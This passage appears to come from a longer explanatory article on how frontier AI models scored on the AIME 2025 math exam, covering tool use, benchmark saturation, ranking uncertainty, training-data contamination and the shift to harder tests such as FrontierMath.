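| Grok 4 Heavy | July | | 100% | Several agents in parallel |
| GPT-5 | August | 94.6% | | One model, high effort |
| GPT-5 pro | August | | 100% | Parallel computation |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December | 100% | | One model, maximum effort |

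OpenAI's launch post (2025) gives the Python scores for o3 and o4-mini, and its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives their scores without tools. xAI published its Grok 4 results as a chart, and Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4* lists the numbers. The list gives 98.4% for Grok 4 with tools, the same as OpenAI's Python score for o3, so the figure may be mislabeled. If the figure is o3's, xAI treated OpenAI more fairly than it had in the Grok 3 chart.

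The scores without tools rose from 86.7% to 100% in under nine months, a gain of four problems, but they didn't rise at every launch. Google's May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.0%, below the March version, and GPT-5.1 scored 94.0%, slightly below GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 95.0%. GPT-5.2 was the first model in this group to score 100% without tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

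People repeating the scores could easily leave out the test conditions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gives a score of 94.6% without tools and warns against directly comparing scores with and without tools. A subheading in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* gave the result as "100% in AIME 2025 Math" without mentioning Python. According to The Day After AI's *OpenAI GPT-5 Pro Scores 100% on AIME 2025 Math Exam*, GPT-5 pro, a version that uses more computation on each question, achieved the perfect score with Python.

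Lambert's question about Grok 3's computation also applies to Grok 4 Heavy. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes it as a system that considers several hypotheses at once. Its agents check one another's work, so it does more than take a majority vote, but it still uses several times the computation of a single attempt.

### What Python does to an AIME problem

Problem 15 of AIME I shows how much a model gains from running code. The solver must count the ordered triples of positive integers (*a*, *b*, *c*), each no larger than 729 (3⁶), for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 2,187 (3⁷), and give the last three digits of the count.

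A student has to find some structure in the cubes. Every cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. Three such remainders add up to a multiple of 9 only if all of them are 0, or if they are 0, 1 and 8 in some order. There are therefore two cases:

- **One number is a multiple of 3.** It can be in any of three positions and has 243 possible values. One of the other two numbers has 486 possible values, and a further argument shows that the last number is then fixed. That makes 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.
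- **All three numbers are multiples of 3.** Each cube then has a factor of 27. Dividing it out leaves a smaller version of the same problem, which has 531,441 solutions.

The total is 885,735, so the answer is 735.

A programmer can solve the problem without any of this by writing three nested loops that try all 387 million triples and count the ones that work. The model only has to turn the question into a few lines of code.

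For this reason, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects to the Python scores in xAI's charts. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs its own benchmarks, argues that the AIME and HMMT organisers wrote the problems for people working by hand and never meant them to stay hard for someone with a computer. It calls some of xAI's charts misleading, but concludes that Grok 4 was the best model at this type of problem. xAI paid for the study, so Epoch AI had little reason to invent a complaint.

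As of July 2025, no model had solved Problem 15, one of the hardest on the exam, in MathArena's tests without tools. With Python, however, o4-mini scored 99.5%, an average of 29.85 of the 30 problems. Even if all its errors were on Problem 15, it must have solved that problem in at least about 85% of its attempts.

There is a case for publishing scores obtained with Python, since people who use these models often have access to code. OpenAI presented its Python results as an example of how well the models use tools, but the AIME is a poor test of that skill because a simple computer search solves so many of its problems. Access to code doesn't make every problem easy. Balunovic and colleagues allowed it only on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems written for programmers, where GPT-5 scored 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.5%.

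Models tend to solve AIME problems by calculation, even without Python. In Problem 9 of AIME I, a parabola is rotated by 60° around the origin, and the task is to find where it crosses the original parabola in one quadrant. Epoch AI found that models work out the equation of the rotated curve and solve a fourth-degree equation. A student might notice that the rotation has the same effect on this parabola as a reflection in a line, so the crossing point must lie on that line, which leaves only a quadratic equation to solve. Epoch AI attributes Grok 4's better scores to longer calculations with fewer mistakes, and I think this is also the most natural explanation for the general rise towards 100%.

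### What saturation looks like

By autumn 2025, MathArena had tested most of these models, with four separate attempts at each problem and no tools. The table shows its AIME results beside the companies' own scores and adds results from CMIMC, a harder 40-problem contest at Carnegie Mellon University. GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it.

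| Model | Company's AIME 2025 score | MathArena's AIME 2025 score | AIME rank, of 51 | CMIMC score | CMIMC rank, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 94.6% | 95.0% ± 3.9 | 1–9 | 90.0% | 1–4 |
| GLM 4.5 | | 93.3% ± 4.5 | 1–12 | 71.3% | 8–17 |
| o4-mini (high) | 92.7% | 91.7% ± 4.9 | 1–15 | 84.4% | 1–8 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 90.8% ± 5.2 | 1–16 | 83.1% | 2–8 |
| o3 (high) | 88.9% | 89.2% ± 5.6 | 2–18 | 78.8% | 3–12 |
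| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0%* | 87.5% ± 5.9 | 4–23 | 58.1% | 18–19 |

*This is the figure in xAI's Grok 4 chart. Google's scores for the March and May versions were 86.7% and 83.0%.

The companies' scores without tools in the table are all within about a percentage point of MathArena's. Among the GPT-5 models, GPT-5 mini had the largest gap, scoring 91.1% in OpenAI's test and 87.5% in MathArena's, a difference of about one problem.

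The ranks are much less certain. To compare two models, the MathArena team repeatedly swaps their results on the same problems at random. If the swaps rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, the team counts the difference as significant. GPT-5's range of 1–9 means that no model did significantly better and 42 did significantly worse, leaving eight that the test could not separate from it. For Grok 4, there were 15 such models. Three models did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the test could not separate it from 19 others.

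The exam is now saturated, meaning the top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPT-5 got six of its 120 answers wrong, Grok 4 got 11 wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15 wrong. A few hard problems could decide their order. The ranges would probably be wider still for a different year's exam, because the test counts four answers to the same problem as separate evidence.

Older and cheaper models had also become hard to tell apart from the leaders by their AIME 2025 scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than a point above o3-mini (high) on AIME 2025, but 15 points above it on HMMT. Grok 4 and the smaller Grok 4 Fast both scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, although Grok 4 cost an average of $7.56 per run through a contest and Grok 4 Fast cost $0.18.

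Scores spread out again on CMIMC. GLM 4.5 scored 2.5 points higher than Grok 4 on AIME 2025, but 12 points lower on CMIMC and 15 points lower on HMMT. Grok 4 was the stronger model on both of these harder contests, which could not be seen from the AIME scores. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.5 points on AIME 2025 and by almost 32 on CMIMC, but this example exaggerates the effect, since GPT-5 led by only six points on HMMT and Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have had particular trouble with CMIMC.

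### Scores on problems with public answers

Every model in the two tables above came out after the problems and answers were online, so its training data could have included them, a risk that MathArena's February tests guarded against. *The Memo*, an AI newsletter, pointed this out when Grok 4 Heavy scored 100% (lifearchitect, 2025).

The risk differs between models. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of its training data should predate the exam, though Google could still have used the exam to choose between versions of the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here* gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2, more than six months after the exam. By then, solutions to all 30 problems had been online long enough to appear in its training data many times.

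GPT-5 came out six months after the exam and still made mistakes on it, and GPT-5.1 did no better, which is some evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers. But contamination can matter near the top of the scale even if a model hasn't memorised the whole exam. The rise from GPT-5's 94.6% to GPT-5.2's 100% is only 1.6 problems. Seeing good solutions to two hard problems during training could account for all of it, but so could better mathematics, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

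Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the test that gave Grok 4 Heavy its perfect score. When Epoch AI studied the model, xAI did not offer it through an API, which evaluators usually use to run many questions automatically. The version on xAI's website tended to search the web, and it often found write-ups of the problems that Epoch AI wanted it to solve unaided.

Even a perfect score on unseen problems would leave much uncertainty about a model's true success rate. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would get all 30 right about 4% of the time, so a score of 100% on one exam is only just enough to rule out a true success rate of 90% on similar problems.

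### The exam in 2026

Vals AI has stopped running the exam on new models because scores have saturated. Its *AIME* (2026), last updated on 16 April, combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, with eight attempts at each of the 60 problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview finished first with 98.13%, or nine wrong answers out of 480. GPT-5.2 and Muse Spark tied for second with 96.88%, or 15 wrong answers.

The top 12 models all scored between 95.4% and 98.1%, a range of less than two problems. Zhu and colleagues had found that switching between public copies of the exam could change a small model's score by up to 3.9 points. The effect may well be smaller for strong models, but a difference of less than two problems is still a weak basis for ranking them.

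GPT-5.2's result is also slightly inconsistent with the 100% that OpenAI reported for AIME 2025. If it had answered every 2025 problem correctly in these tests too, it must have scored about 94% on the 2024 exam, even though Vals AI had earlier found that models usually did better on the 2024 problems. It more likely missed a few problems from both years, perhaps because Vals AI used a lower effort setting than OpenAI's maximum.

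The exam can still separate weaker models. In the same results, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 88.8% and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.7%. Scores were much further apart when models answered without a long chain of working. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.9% in that mode and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 27.1%. Researchers also still test small open-weight models on AIME 2025, as Oladri and colleagues did in 2026. The exam is now too easy for the best open-weight models. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 95.6% in the Vals AI tests, level with Claude Opus 4.6.

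In autumn 2025, Balunovic and colleagues predicted that contests graded only on final answers might saturate "possibly as early as 2026", and they were right about the AIME. HMMT was close behind. OpenAI reported 99.4% for GPT-5.2 on the February 2025 contest, though its problems had also been public for ten months. Models released before a new AIME can't have seen its answers, but new problems don't make the exam harder. If a model gets 29 of 30 problems right on a new exam, a better model can gain only one more.

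Companies turned to harder tests such as FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mostly private problems, which range up to research level. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on AIME 2025. Even with Python, the same model scored 40.3% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 14.6% on the fourth and hardest.
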